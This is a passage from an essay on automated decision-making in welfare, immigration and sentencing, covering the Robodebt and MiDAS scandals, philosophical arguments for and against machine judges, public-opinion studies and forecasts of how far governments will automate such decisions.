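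The commission's report, published in July 2023, showed that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method didn't fit the law. It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denied. In September 2024 the public service commissioner found that twelve officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Some who still worked for the government received reprimands, fines or demotions. Those who had left, including two former heads of department, could not be formally sanctioned. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

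### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia's by automating findings of fraud. Its MiDAS system, introduced in October 2013, compared claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings over weeks in which the person had not worked. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Anyone who didn't reply within about ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

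The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and about 93% were wrong. Of roughly 31,000 other findings that involved staff, about 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate shows that involving staff didn't make the system safe. Estimates of the number of people falsely accused run as high as about 40,000.

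Appeals, legal clinics and a federal lawsuit filed in April 2015 exposed the errors. The agency stopped making fully automated findings later that year, and the review followed as part of a 2017 settlement. The state refunded about $21 million. Victims also wanted compensation for harm from the seizures, which had pushed some into bankruptcy. It took until 2022 for Michigan's supreme court to rule, by four votes to three, that they could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state then settled for $20 million.

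The state moved the agency's director to another job in 2017. A federal lawsuit against individual officials and software companies ended in 2023 without a finding that any of them was liable.

Matthias's argument explains neither scandal, because people wrote the rules and a clerk with a calculator could have reproduced the Australian sums. Accountability failed because victims could not get their cases to anyone with the power to stop the system. The Australian tribunal could cancel one debt but not the method behind it, and lawyers who understood the problem did not control the scheme. By the time investigators had established who knew what, some of those people had retired or left their posts, which weakened the sanctions.

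A learning system could add Matthias's problem to these. Investigators of Robodebt had a formula they could compare with the statute. If the program had been a language model, they would first have had to work out what it was doing.

### Human judges leave gaps too

A person harmed by a human judge can't easily obtain justice either, though critics of automation sometimes write as though they could. Terry couldn't sue a human judge for an excessive sentence. He could appeal, but he might have served most of the extra months before he won. Under English law, the state compensates people for miscarriages of justice only where a new fact shows that they did not commit the offence. Terry did break the man's jaw, so he would get no compensation for 14 unnecessary months in prison.

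People harmed by wrong immigration decisions have a similar problem. In 2018 the Home Office acknowledged it might have wrongly removed 83 people of the Windrush generation, who had come to Britain legally from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries decades earlier. The home secretary resigned, though for misleading Parliament about removal targets, and many victims waited years for compensation.

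Judges can face consequences short of a lawsuit. Two federal judges withdrew opinions that contained made-up citations after an intern for one and a law clerk for the other had used generative AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that both had to explain themselves after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to them. In Bovens's terms, they faced questions from a forum and public embarrassment, though the report mentions no formal penalty. The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree that relied on fake cases.

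Judicial immunity also has limits. A family court judge in West Virginia led a search of a man's home during a dispute. According to the Institute for Justice (2022), whose lawyers represented the man, the state's highest court censured and fined her, and a federal court denied her immunity because searching a house is not a judicial act.

All these judges were identifiable people with a reputation and a position to lose. A fully automated court would have no such person, but its errors would be easier to trace than a judge's. Once Australia admitted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records and find hundreds of thousands of victims. Nobody could compile a similar list of the people a judge sentenced too harshly because he was tired. A faulty program can harm far more people than a bad judge can, but a government that is willing to look can also find and compensate far more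 of the victims.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Putting a named official in charge of each system would help if that person could delay its launch and switch it off. Busuioc argues that managers who adopt a tool should be responsible for having it independently tested and for monitoring it afterwards. Naming a junior supervisor instead would only create another person who takes the blame for a system they don't control. Judging by Robodebt, sanctions should also apply after someone leaves the job, or a senior official could avoid them by retiring before the inquiry reports.

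Keeping good records is a small burden compared with the harm they can reveal. For each case, the agency would store the file, the software version, its output and any later change. Terry's lawyer could then run the file again without the name of the estate and show that the sentence was shorter. The lawyer would need the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn, so the contract should require the supplier to keep a working copy. The people affected also need access to the records. A log that only the agency could read would have done little for the victims of Robodebt, because the government already had the crucial legal advice in its own files.

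A duty to give reasons works well for a fixed rule, because the rule is the reason, but it is less reliable for complex models. Busuioc warns that programs which explain another program's output only approximate how it works, and she would prefer governments to use models simple enough to understand directly. A language model can also write reasons for a decision it didn't make. Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, cites a study of Chinese judges who decided the case first, had a model write the reasoning, and then revised it. An appeal court could still check whether the reasons attached to Terry's sentence were lawful, but those reasons wouldn't show how the estate affected the sentence.

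Appeal to a human is probably the most valuable protection, provided it comes early enough. Yonas needs it before his flight, so the law would have to suspend every automated removal until the person had received notice, a lawyer and a hearing. The law could also let a court quickly grant bail to someone like Terry if his sentence looks wrong. The appeal body needs power over the system as well as the case. If a tribunal finds a fault that affects other people, the agency should have to appeal within a fixed time or re-examine every similar case. Such a rule might have stopped Robodebt in 2017.

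Under the last proposal, strict liability, the state pays for wrongful harm and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Terry would not have to argue about who could have foreseen the effect of the estate. The agency would also have a reason to prevent errors. If a program makes 50,000 decisions a year, 1% are wrong, and each error does £20,000 of harm, the bill is £10 million a year, or £200 per decision. The agency would save money on any checks that removed the errors for less than that. But if only one victim in ten claims, the expected bill falls to £20 per decision, and the agency has less reason to prevent errors. The agency should therefore have to find the victims and pay them without waiting for a claim.

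Strict liability works best where the error is clear, as it is for Yonas. It is harder to apply to an asylum refusal that depended on an officer's or a program's assessment of someone's credibility, because nobody may be able to show that the refusal was wrong. The money would also come from taxpayers, though the state could recover some of it from a supplier whose product was defective. The state would still need a separate inquiry, with power over current and former officials, to find out who had ignored the warnings.

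## Would a machine judge be objectionable even if it were accurate?

Even an accurate machine judge would probably be objectionable for prison sentences, unless people acting for the public had decided what it would punish and how severely. The moral case for having a human decide is weaker for ordinary visas, because a refusal isn't a punishment, but people who seek asylum or face removal have other reasons to want a human to decide.

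Many objections to machine judges are complaints about mistakes. To set those aside, suppose a program sentences at least as well as a competent judge. Anyone who still objects has to explain why a correct decision is objectionable when a machine makes it.

### The case for handing it over

In *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020), the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen argues that the state has a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence. He thinks a well-designed program would come closer than human judges, who are bad at weighing many factors at once. He concludes that the state ought to use such a program if nothing else counts against it.

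Thomsen doesn't want to train this program on old cases. He believes European and English-speaking countries punish too harshly, so a model trained on their past sentences would repeat the injustice more consistently. Instead, people would write the program by hand, using a theory of just sentencing to decide which factors matter and how much.

This is also his answer to the complaint that every case is unique. Terry's case has endless features, such as his victim's favourite breakfast cereal, but only a few bear on what he deserves. The proposal is less radical than it sounds, because a prosecutor would still choose the charge, and a judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances, such as Terry lashing out after an insult, and enter the answer.

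Theories of just sentencing disagree, and Thomsen suggests combining them. Suppose the designers think a theory that recommends 30 days in prison has a 45% chance of being right, one that recommends 180 days has a 30% chance, and one that recommends 135 days has a 25% chance. The average of the three sentences, weighted by those chances, is about 101 days.

However, many theories treat an excessive sentence as worse than one that is too lenient. If each day too many counts twice as much as each day too few, the best compromise drops to 30 days, a cut of more than two-thirds. No test of the program's performance could show whether that weighting was the right choice.

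In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh would evaluate an AI judge by its results, whatever goes on inside it. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, would read opinions by the program and by about ten human judges on the same cases, without knowing who wrote which. The program would be good enough if it persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human judge did. It would start by drafting opinions for judges and be promoted once they almost never needed to correct it, much as a law firm promotes a junior lawyer. Its ability to find facts would need a separate test, using recorded testimony from cases where the truth is known.

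Volokh chose persuasion as the test because lawyers often can't agree on a correct answer. But a gifted writer might persuade one panel that Terry should get 24 months and another that he should get 38. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of practice at resisting manipulation, and that it makes little sense to call a judge bad if her decisions keep persuading you. His reply would be stronger if the panel read the best argument for each sentence before choosing, much as he suggests for judges who use AI drafts.

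### Complaints that a better program would answer

Thomsen thinks his program could do at least as well as a human judge on privacy, secrecy and bias. It would need no more information about Terry than a judge needs. The state could publish the program, and if it was hard to follow, that would be because the theory behind it was complicated, which would trouble a human judge too. It would have no biased training data. A factor such as earlier convictions might still weigh more heavily on some ethnic groups, but the same would happen with any judge who applied the same theory.

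These replies apply only to the handwritten program he describes, so a government that bought a language model from a company couldn't use them.

Volokh worries most about hacking and hidden faults. Criminals can bribe or threaten human judges too, but one program might decide every case in a jurisdiction, so they would gain far more by corrupting it. This is a serious practical problem that good enough security would solve.

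Thomsen's main worry is what he calls penal populism, in which politicians win votes from a poorly informed public by promising harsher punishment. In some countries, judges use their discretion to soften the results. Officials would write a sentencing program under the same political pressure, and no judge would be left to soften its sentences. He concludes, somewhat gloomily, that states perhaps ought not to try to automate sentencing.

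This objection is a prediction that the real program would be inaccurate, so it would not apply to a program that did reach just sentences. But it still matters who decides what counts as accurate, because a minister who could change one weight in the program could lengthen thousands of sentences overnight.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

*Justice by Algorithm*, a 2023 paper in *Criminal Justice Ethics*, holds accuracy constant by comparing two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs every case herself, while Judge Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, which is exactly as good as Judy at finding the right sentence. Is anything lost if judges behave like Joe?

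The paper's answer starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between punishments and mere penalties, such as parking fines. A punishment also expresses the community's resentment and disapproval. If Terry goes to prison, the man whose jaw he broke can see that other people take his rights seriously. A longer sentence marks a worse crime, and Judy expresses that judgement when she gives Terry more time than she gave the last man. Joe doesn't, because he has formed no view of either case. He can explain why he relies on ProTRACTOR, but it would be pointless to ask him why Terry got 30 months instead of 24.

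One could reply that legislatures already condemn people without knowing who they are. English law requires judges to impose a life sentence for murder, yet hardly anyone would say that the judge's lack of choice stops the sentence from expressing disapproval.

*Justice by Algorithm* allows for this. It requires "meaningful public control", which means people with the standing to act for the political community must be responsible for each sentence, but they needn't be judges. Officials who design a program can condemn Terry through it if they understand why it treats some offenders more severely than others. A private company can build the program if public bodies specify closely enough what it must do. A programmer's personal disapproval would not count, because Terry's victim needs recognition from his community, not from a stranger.

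The argument therefore rules out only some software. It would probably allow Thomsen's handwritten program if a parliament adopted the program's weights. It would rule out COMPAS as long as its owner keeps the weights secret, and also a language model that added months to Terry's sentence because of the estate where Terry lives, since no public official ever decided that people from there deserve longer sentences.

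Even a program that qualifies would condemn Terry only as an instance of a type. Its designers would have decided years earlier how bad it is to break someone's jaw after an insult. That may be enough for a routine shoplifting, but it seems inadequate for a crime with facts nobody anticipated, where the victim wants to know what the court thought of this particular attack.

A state could also have the judge condemn the crime in words and let software set the length of the sentence. But if a judge called an assault appalling and the software then set a sentence of one week, most people would take the sentence as the court's real opinion of the crime.

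### A visa refusal does not condemn anyone

Nasrin has done nothing wrong by applying to see her brother, and a refusal doesn't imply that she has. It involves even less blame than a parking fine, which at least follows a breach of the rules. The argument about condemnation therefore gives no reason to insist that a human decide applications for travel permits or ordinary visas.

Some immigration decisions do imply blame. Many legal systems treat the deportation of a foreign offender as an administrative measure, but the offender may reasonably experience it as a second punishment. Refusing asylum on the ground that the applicant invented his torture amounts to calling him a liar. Granting asylum can also imply that the applicant's government is to blame for persecuting him, and a foreign ministry might not want to leave that accusation to software.

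However, the harm a decision does is separate from the condemnation it expresses. Removing Yonas to Eritrea would condemn him less than a month in an English prison would, but it would hurt him far more. Anyone who wants a human to decide removals therefore needs a different argument.

The distinction is awkward in the case of Joe, the passenger without a ticket, because Parliament kept his offence as a crime when it could have made it a civil penalty. His online conviction therefore expresses disapproval. Ministers and Parliament would control the standard fine, which probably satisfies the test of public control. But an offence too trivial for anyone to read the file may not be serious enough for a criminal conviction.

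### Can a judgment rest on word patterns?

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to AI judges even if their judgments match a good human judge's word for word. He imagines two creatures that take over the courts. One is a Martian who knows physics so well that he can predict where the ink would have landed on a human judge's page. The other is a "syntax monster" that makes the same prediction from patterns of words in earlier texts.

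Imagine a monster that decides cases from how particles, or words, are arranged. If it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the true answer is that the particles or words were arranged in a certain way. That explains the order but does not justify it. Afrouzi thinks every AI judge that works from statistical correlations has this problem, however advanced it is. An economist's forecast is different because it already rests on correlations, so the monster could take over that job and nothing would be missing.

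Volokh asks only that an AI judge offer reasons that support its decision, even if they aren't the reasons that produced it. He points out that human judges often can't tell why they believed a witness and find their reasons afterwards.

Afrouzi answers that people only suspect this of a human judge but would know it of the machine. He adds that when the law allows several outcomes, as it often does, an outcome is right partly because it was reached by weighing reasons. This is his best point, and it applies to the length of Terry's sentence. If nothing in the law makes 27 months more correct than 29, a program can't gain authority by picking the correct number.

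But the thought experiment proves less than it seems to. A Martian could also describe a human judge as a collection of particles, and that wouldn't mean she had ignored the law. Since the two creatures copy a good judge perfectly, their orders would change whenever a legally relevant fact changed, which is a large part of acting on reasons. Researchers can check a real model for this by removing Terry's guilty plea, or the name of his estate, from his file and running the model again. Afrouzi could insist that reacting to a reason is different from accepting it as one, and no experiment on the output would settle that.

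His argument also applies only to systems that rely on correlations. If a program takes a third off a sentence for an early guilty plea, it is applying a rule that Parliament can defend. Afrouzi includes automated payment orders among the practices he would challenge, but software that issues an order because the debtor missed a deadline is also following a rule.

### Mercy and being heard

One objection to machine judges is that judging people calls for human virtues such as wisdom and mercy. Volokh introduces it by quoting a waltz that the Russian songwriter Yuliy Kim wrote in 1968 for two lawyers who defended Soviet dissidents. The lawyer in the song looks at the judges' grey hair and wrinkles, recognizes people like himself, and can't see how they fail to understand others like them.

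Volokh responds that defendants need compassionate judgments, whether or not the judge feels compassion. If compassion matters, the panel can score the opinions for it, and the program's opinions might score higher than those of human judges.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, is more sceptical about mercy itself. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right. That is true, but Terry can still have good reason to prefer a court where mercy is possible. A program that takes off three months whenever an offender has a dying parent is applying a rule, and mercy is most valuable in cases the rules didn't foresee. But a judge who is free to show mercy can also reserve it for people who remind him of his son, and an asylum applicant in San Francisco who is assigned the strictest judge doesn't benefit from the leniency of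 others.

People may also want a human to hear them even if it won't change the result. Huq doubts that this is a matter of dignity. A busy court can humiliate a person, because a powerful stranger who may simply dislike them goes through their failings in public and decides in minutes. Some people might prefer a machine for that reason. He mentions a therapy chatbot that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

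This is a fair criticism of bad hearings, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing without a hearing. An asylum interview may be the only time anyone in authority listens to an applicant describe what happened to him in detention. A model could transcribe his account and perhaps ask better questions than a tired officer, but it is much less clear that a model could acknowledge what he went through. Strictly, this supports giving him a human listener, not a human decision-maker, though a listener with no influence on the outcome would be a poor substitute for a hearing.

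### Huq's alternative

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq uses her story to explain why he doesn't think everyone needs a right to a human decision, although it seems to show that they do.

Huq would count all the mistakes a procedure makes, not only the memorable ones. Human reviewers can reverse good decisions as well as bad ones, and he thinks American sentencing shows the danger. After *Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the gap between strict and lenient judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial gaps grew too. The wider gap between judges is weaker evidence than Huq suggests, because consistent sentences can still be wrong. The wider racial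 gaps are harder to explain innocently.

Huq also considers and rejects other grounds for the right. One is that the state shouldn't treat people according to statistics about others. If it did, people would have less reason to behave well, since their own conduct would affect the outcome less. Huq answers that deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's. That seems wrong, because Terry has an obvious interest in being able to stay out of prison by not hitting anyone.

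Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one, which people could enforce in court. The tool could not rely on flawed data, and it would have to meet normal industry performance standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves most of the details open.

For Nasrin, it might mean demanding evidence that the visa software's predictions match what happens. If the software gives a group of applicants a 20% chance of overstaying, about 20 in every 100 should overstay. If she won, the authority would have to fix the tool for everybody, whereas a human review would fix only her own case. But she would need an expert and the authority's data to bring this challenge, while anyone can ask for a human review. A legislature could grant both rights.

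Huq would use machines only for predictions for which enough past data exists, and not for decisions with an ethical element, so he is not arguing for machine judges. Under his limits, a program could estimate Terry's risk of reoffending but not decide how long he deserves to spend in prison. Most asylum decisions would also be excluded, because nobody has a record of which past claims were true.

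Huq also discusses an objection that gets stronger as the machine gets more accurate. Human decisions are slow and expensive, which limits how much power a state can use. If each removal order takes an officer an afternoon, the number of officers caps the number of removals. An accurate program would remove that cap, so a government could pursue everyone in the country with an expired visa. Some voters would welcome that, but others tolerate strict immigration laws only because officials enforce them unevenly. Huq accepts that such limits can be useful but doubts that an individual right is the best way to create them. A legislature that wanted fewer removals could restrict them directly.

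### How people rate robot judges

Courts depend on people accepting their decisions, so public opinion about machine judges matters, even though it can't settle whether using them is wrong. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human.

Participants saw less difference in fairness between human and robot courts when the robot court offered a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. In some circumstances, they thought a robot court was no less fair than a human one. They doubted the AI's accuracy and thoroughness more than the litigant's chance to speak or the judge's ability to understand the litigant. If that is typical, better performance could answer much of the public's objection, even if philosophers still object.

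Explanations seem to help outside the courtroom too. Henning and Langenbach found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that people see public decisions as fairer when they come with reasons.

The largest of these studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), is less comforting. In its two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among some others.

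Many people would be satisfied with Judge Joe. A government that wanted to automate sentencing could keep a judge to sign the results and easily get most of the public acceptance, whether or not the signature protected anyone.

*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) describes another experiment, in which Fine and colleagues tested 1,800 people and found a significant preference for judges who relied purely on their own expertise. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the previous result, because people may prefer a judge who uses no AI and still regard a judge who checks its work as fair. Zhang and Xu also cite surveys in which 70% of the public supported AI in supporting roles, but only 2% highly trusted language models for key decisions.

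Opinions like these can change quickly. Volokh gives the example of in vitro fertilisation. In a 1969 poll, 26% of Americans approved of it and 62% disapproved. By 1978, the year the first baby conceived that way was born, 60% approved and 28% disapproved. Experience could also turn people against robot judges, particularly if the first ones they hear about make a mistake like the one that sent Yonas to Eritrea.

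## How likely are governments to hand over these decisions?

Over the next ten years, governments will probably let software grant more permits and impose more small penalties on its own. They are unlikely to let it send people to prison, refuse asylum or order removals with no human involved. A person will probably keep signing those decisions, but may spend less and less time on each one.

### A forecast from 2017

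Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, observe that algorithms mostly advise officials, especially in areas with serious consequences, where "full automation seems inappropriate or far off". The quotation is from a 2017 article by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, published five years before ChatGPT was released.

Calling automation inappropriate is a moral judgement, and governments may automate these decisions anyway. Calling it "far off" is a prediction, but it is hard to prove wrong because it has no date.

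Busuioc gave some reasons in 2020 why people still made most of these decisions. European law restricted solely automated decisions. Officials had to give reasons for their decisions and could not delegate that duty to a machine, and serious cases seemed to need human discretion and expertise. She also saw little discernible progress towards human-level AI.

Some of this is now out of date, because language models draft tentative rulings in Los Angeles and Britain has relaxed its version of the European rule. The point about discretion has held up better, because nobody has found a way to check whether a program weighed Terry's blame correctly.

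### Who expects machines to take over?

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), the American law professor Cary Coglianese writes that the United States is "perhaps only a few decades away" from government agencies that run on machine learning. His main example is disability benefits, for which the government handles as many as 2.5 million claims a year. A program could import a claimant's medical records, estimate the chance that she qualifies, and approve the claim if the chance is high enough.

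Coglianese thinks American administrative law could accommodate automated decisions. An official who fines a company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, but only show that it reads accurately. An agency could likewise describe its program in general terms and show that it had tested the results against those of the existing process. Courts usually defer to agencies on such technical questions.

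The comparison works only where there is something to test the program against. An engineer can check a thermometer with a better thermometer, but there is no better instrument for checking whether an asylum applicant told the truth. Coglianese also points out that a learning algorithm needs a goal that can be stated mathematically. Parliament gave the English courts five purposes of sentencing but didn't specify how much weight each should get. His forecast is therefore more convincing for benefits and permits than for prison or asylum. His article is also about agencies, not criminal courts.

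Buckland calls the development and deployment of AI judges "probably inevitable". Estonia's supposed robot judge, which both he and Coglianese mention, shouldn't count as evidence that a government had already begun handing over these decisions, because the Estonian justice ministry denies that the project existed.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, helps to decide what English courts adopt, so his predictions are worth considering. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a lecture he gave in Edinburgh in April, he said that "basic economics" would lead machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He went further in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), given in Sydney in August, calling it inevitable that AI would itself be the judge "in some fields in some places".

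Sir Geoffrey Vos has in mind automated decisions about money, such as damages for injuries and the value of shares in a company dispute, and is not predicting automated criminal sentencing. According to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026), he said at the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives".

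In the Edinburgh lecture, Vos also argued that humans will remain important. He expects them to make the final appeal decisions about basic rights, develop the law as society changes, and explain machine decisions to people who need time to accept them. He said the public's confidence in the system matters as much as the results. But a person can explain a decision without having made it, so his reasons support keeping humans as appeal judges more strongly than as the judges who first hear a case.

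John Roberts, the chief justice of the United States, predicted in his annual report for 2023 that human judges would be around "for a while", but that AI would change their work. He gave the example of a judge deciding at sentencing whether a defendant's remorse is sincere, a judgment that can depend on a shaking hand or a moment's hesitation.

Roberts and Vos disagree less than it seems, because Roberts's example is a sentencing hearing and Vos's examples are calculations of money. None of these forecasts includes a probability, and only Coglianese gives even a rough date.

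### Long queues and cheap signatures

The pressure to automate comes mainly from waiting times. The Crown Court in England and Wales, which handles serious crime, had more than 60,000 outstanding cases at the end of 2022, a near-record figure that Buckland cites. The backlog has grown since. The Home Office had about 62,000 asylum cases awaiting a first decision in September 2025.

Long delays make automated decisions attractive even to the people whose cases are being decided. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes*, Vos says that an AI could assess damages for an injury in a couple of minutes, while a judge's decision might take two years. An injured person who needs the money may not mind much whether a judge or a machine calculates the amount. But Vos warned in his Edinburgh lecture that countries with large backlogs may adopt machine decisions without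 properly considering whether they suit the type of case.

AI may be making the queues longer too. Vos says that almost every litigant now consults a chatbot before seeing a lawyer, and that this is leading people to bring more cases. He welcomes this as better access to justice, but says the courts will need AI to process the additional cases. Visa and asylum applicants could add to the workload of immigration offices in the same way. If an applicant can produce a forty-page appeal in ten minutes, officials who read every page themselves will fall behind.

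Judges are also getting used to AI tools. Vos says he uses language models every day to find things out, and checks the answers. He thinks some judges may be tempted to use them in ways the official guidance forbids. He also reports extensive use of AI to inform judges in China, Brazil and Argentina.

Cost is a weak reason to remove the final human, though it is usually the first reason people give for automation. Suppose an official costs £30 an hour and spends a full day of seven and a half hours on each asylum case. Deciding 62,000 cases would cost about £14 million. If software did most of the work and the official checked each result for two minutes, the cost would fall to about £62,000, not counting the software. Removing the official would then save only another £62,000.

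A minister who abolished the requirement for a human signature would have to change the law, defend the change in court and accept responsibility for every mistake, all to save very little money. Shortening the review before the signature would save much more and may not require a new law. This is the main reason to expect that harsh decisions will keep a human signature even if software improves a great deal.

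### Blame, lawyers and scandals

Politicians may also want to keep a person in the process so that they have someone to blame. If an official signs Yonas's removal order, the minister can discipline the official and promise better training, but if no official is involved, the minister has to defend the decision to use the program. This motive is plausible but hard to measure, and it could also favor automation, since a minister might find it convenient to blame a software company.

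Lawyers are a stronger obstacle in the courts than in immigration offices. Objections from Taiwan's bar association and other groups helped stop a tool that would only have drafted judgments. Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, calls his approach to AI "relatively conservative", and his concerns include bias, made-up information and the confident tone of wrong answers. Vos replies that humans are biased too, and that lawyers who resist AI may look as if they are protecting their own jobs. Judges can often block changes to how courts work, but visa officers have no comparable power, and most visa applicants live abroad and cannot vote.

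Lawsuits have had mixed results. The Home Office dropped its visa-streaming tool before a court could rule on it, but Canadian courts have allowed officers to keep using Chinook. A government that loses such a case can often keep using the software after improving the paperwork.

Scandals can make officials more cautious, at least for a while. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc happened to measure this in the Netherlands. They asked people whether a school should renew the contract of a teacher whose low predicted score conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

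In two experiments with members of the public (605 and 904 people), it made no clear difference whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a predictor, and officials' decisions had discriminated against minorities. The civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Those who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms showed no such reluctance, which suggests that the scandal caused it.

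Alon-Barkat and Busuioc can't tell how long the effect lasts. Politicians' caution may not last long. Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, a year after Parliament quashed the convictions based on the Post Office's faulty software.

Buckland identifies a more practical obstacle. If people distrust a fully automated court, more of them will appeal to a human judge, and the court will lose much of the time it saved. Suppose a program decides 10,000 small claims that would each have taken a judge an hour, and each appeal takes a judge two hours. If 10% of the cases go to appeal, judges spend 2,000 hours instead of 10,000. If half go to appeal, judges spend 10,000 hours, as many as they would have without the program.

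Someone facing three years in prison or deportation to Eritrea has more reason to appeal than someone who has lost £200. Automation therefore saves the least time on the most serious decisions, unless the government also restricts appeals.

### Starting small

Governments could reach automated sentencing by starting with trivial penalties and gradually adding more serious ones. Automatic online conviction in England and Wales could be the first step, since ministers already hope to add offences. But the scheme may not have been used to convict anyone yet, and it cannot cover offences that carry a prison sentence unless Parliament changes the law.

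In immigration, automation has already spread from travel permits to the harder question of whether some visitors and spouses are eligible to come to Canada, but so far the Canadian software can only decide in the applicant's favour.

The same process may reach prison and asylum decisions, but that is conjecture. A program can impose a standard fine because the law leaves nothing to weigh. A legislature could make sentencing for assault work the same way, but better software could not. If Parliament set a fixed term of ninety days for a third shoplifting conviction, with no exceptions, a judge would have little to do after the conviction except announce the term, and someone would soon question whether that required a judge.

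A government could similarly simplify asylum by refusing everyone who had passed through a country on a government list. Officials would no longer have to decide whether an applicant was telling the truth about torture, and a program could check the travel records. Laws that remove discretion are therefore a better warning that automation is coming than a new model's score on a legal test.

### Asking people to agree

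Vos thinks courts should not impose a machine's decision on anyone who hasn't freely given informed consent, and that even with consent, machine decisions would require legislation after a careful debate. He also thinks an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he acknowledges that others disagree.

People already accept automated decisions in private disputes. Vos says that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. These are mostly quarrels over purchases, and a company handles them rather than a court.

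In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that resolves disputes outside the courts, went further and announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The value of a claim is capped at either $25,000 or $50,000, according to Vos, who found the announcement unclear. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts the award, which is the arbitrator's binding decision. A human arbitrator then tests the reasoning and reviews the decision.

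This service is still decision support, and the construction payment disputes it handles can't send anyone to prison. Vos had no results to report in August 2026 and was waiting to see how popular the service would be. The most useful figure would be how often the human arbitrators change the draft. If they almost never do, the association will have to decide whether the drafts are excellent or the review is too quick. The parties also face some legal risk, because a court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy.

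In France, academics from the think tank Le Club des Juristes have recommended considering algorithms for compensation claims. The idea could plausibly spread to other disputes about money, because both sides can value speed and mistakes are usually reversible.

Consent is a much weaker safeguard in a criminal court. Suppose Terry is in jail awaiting his sentence for breaking a man's jaw, and the court offers him a machine's decision tomorrow or a judge's in six months. He might accept the machine just to find out when he can go home. American prosecutors already obtain guilty pleas by offering shorter sentences, so courts have long accepted consent given under this kind of pressure. The victim also has an interest in the sentence, but nobody has asked for his consent.

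Vos himself predicts that acceptance of machine decisions in routine cases will "rapidly become automatic" once people see that the decisions are quicker and cheaper. If that happens, a government could reasonably say that almost everyone chooses the machine, and then make the human judge an expensive exception. A right to a human judge would protect Terry only if the wait was short enough for him to use it.

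### How review gets thinner

The easiest way to delegate a decision to software is to keep the judge and give her more cases, which nobody has to think of as replacing her. Suppose a judge works 1,500 hours a year and sentences 500 people, or three hours for each. Software starts to summarise the files and draft her remarks, so the ministry raises her target to 1,000 people and later to 3,000. She now has half an hour for each person, including the hearing.

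Vos says that if a judge receives 1,000 machine-made decisions, economic and time pressures "will inevitably lead to judicial approval". He thinks the hardest problem in this area is distinguishing decisions a machine makes from those it only assists, because software can produce advice much faster than a judge can check it.

The evidence is divided on whether people defer to the software. American judges have often rejected its advice, and in the Dutch experiments the vast majority of participants overrode the prediction. But reports of two-minute visa decisions in Canada suggest that officers there may defer to it.

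Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest why deference might grow. Researchers have documented automation bias mainly in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable machines every day and learn to trust them. Most of the Dutch participants had little experience of algorithms in government, or had just heard about a bad one. Officials who work for years with an accurate program may come to trust it as pilots do. The experiments couldn't test this, because each participant saw the software's advice only briefly.

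Officials might also defer more in some people's cases than in others. In the experiment with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that is often stereotyped. They did this with the human expert's scores as well as the algorithm's. An official with little time may therefore check the software's refusals least carefully when they match his prejudices. The civil servants in the later experiment didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

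### Estimates for 2036

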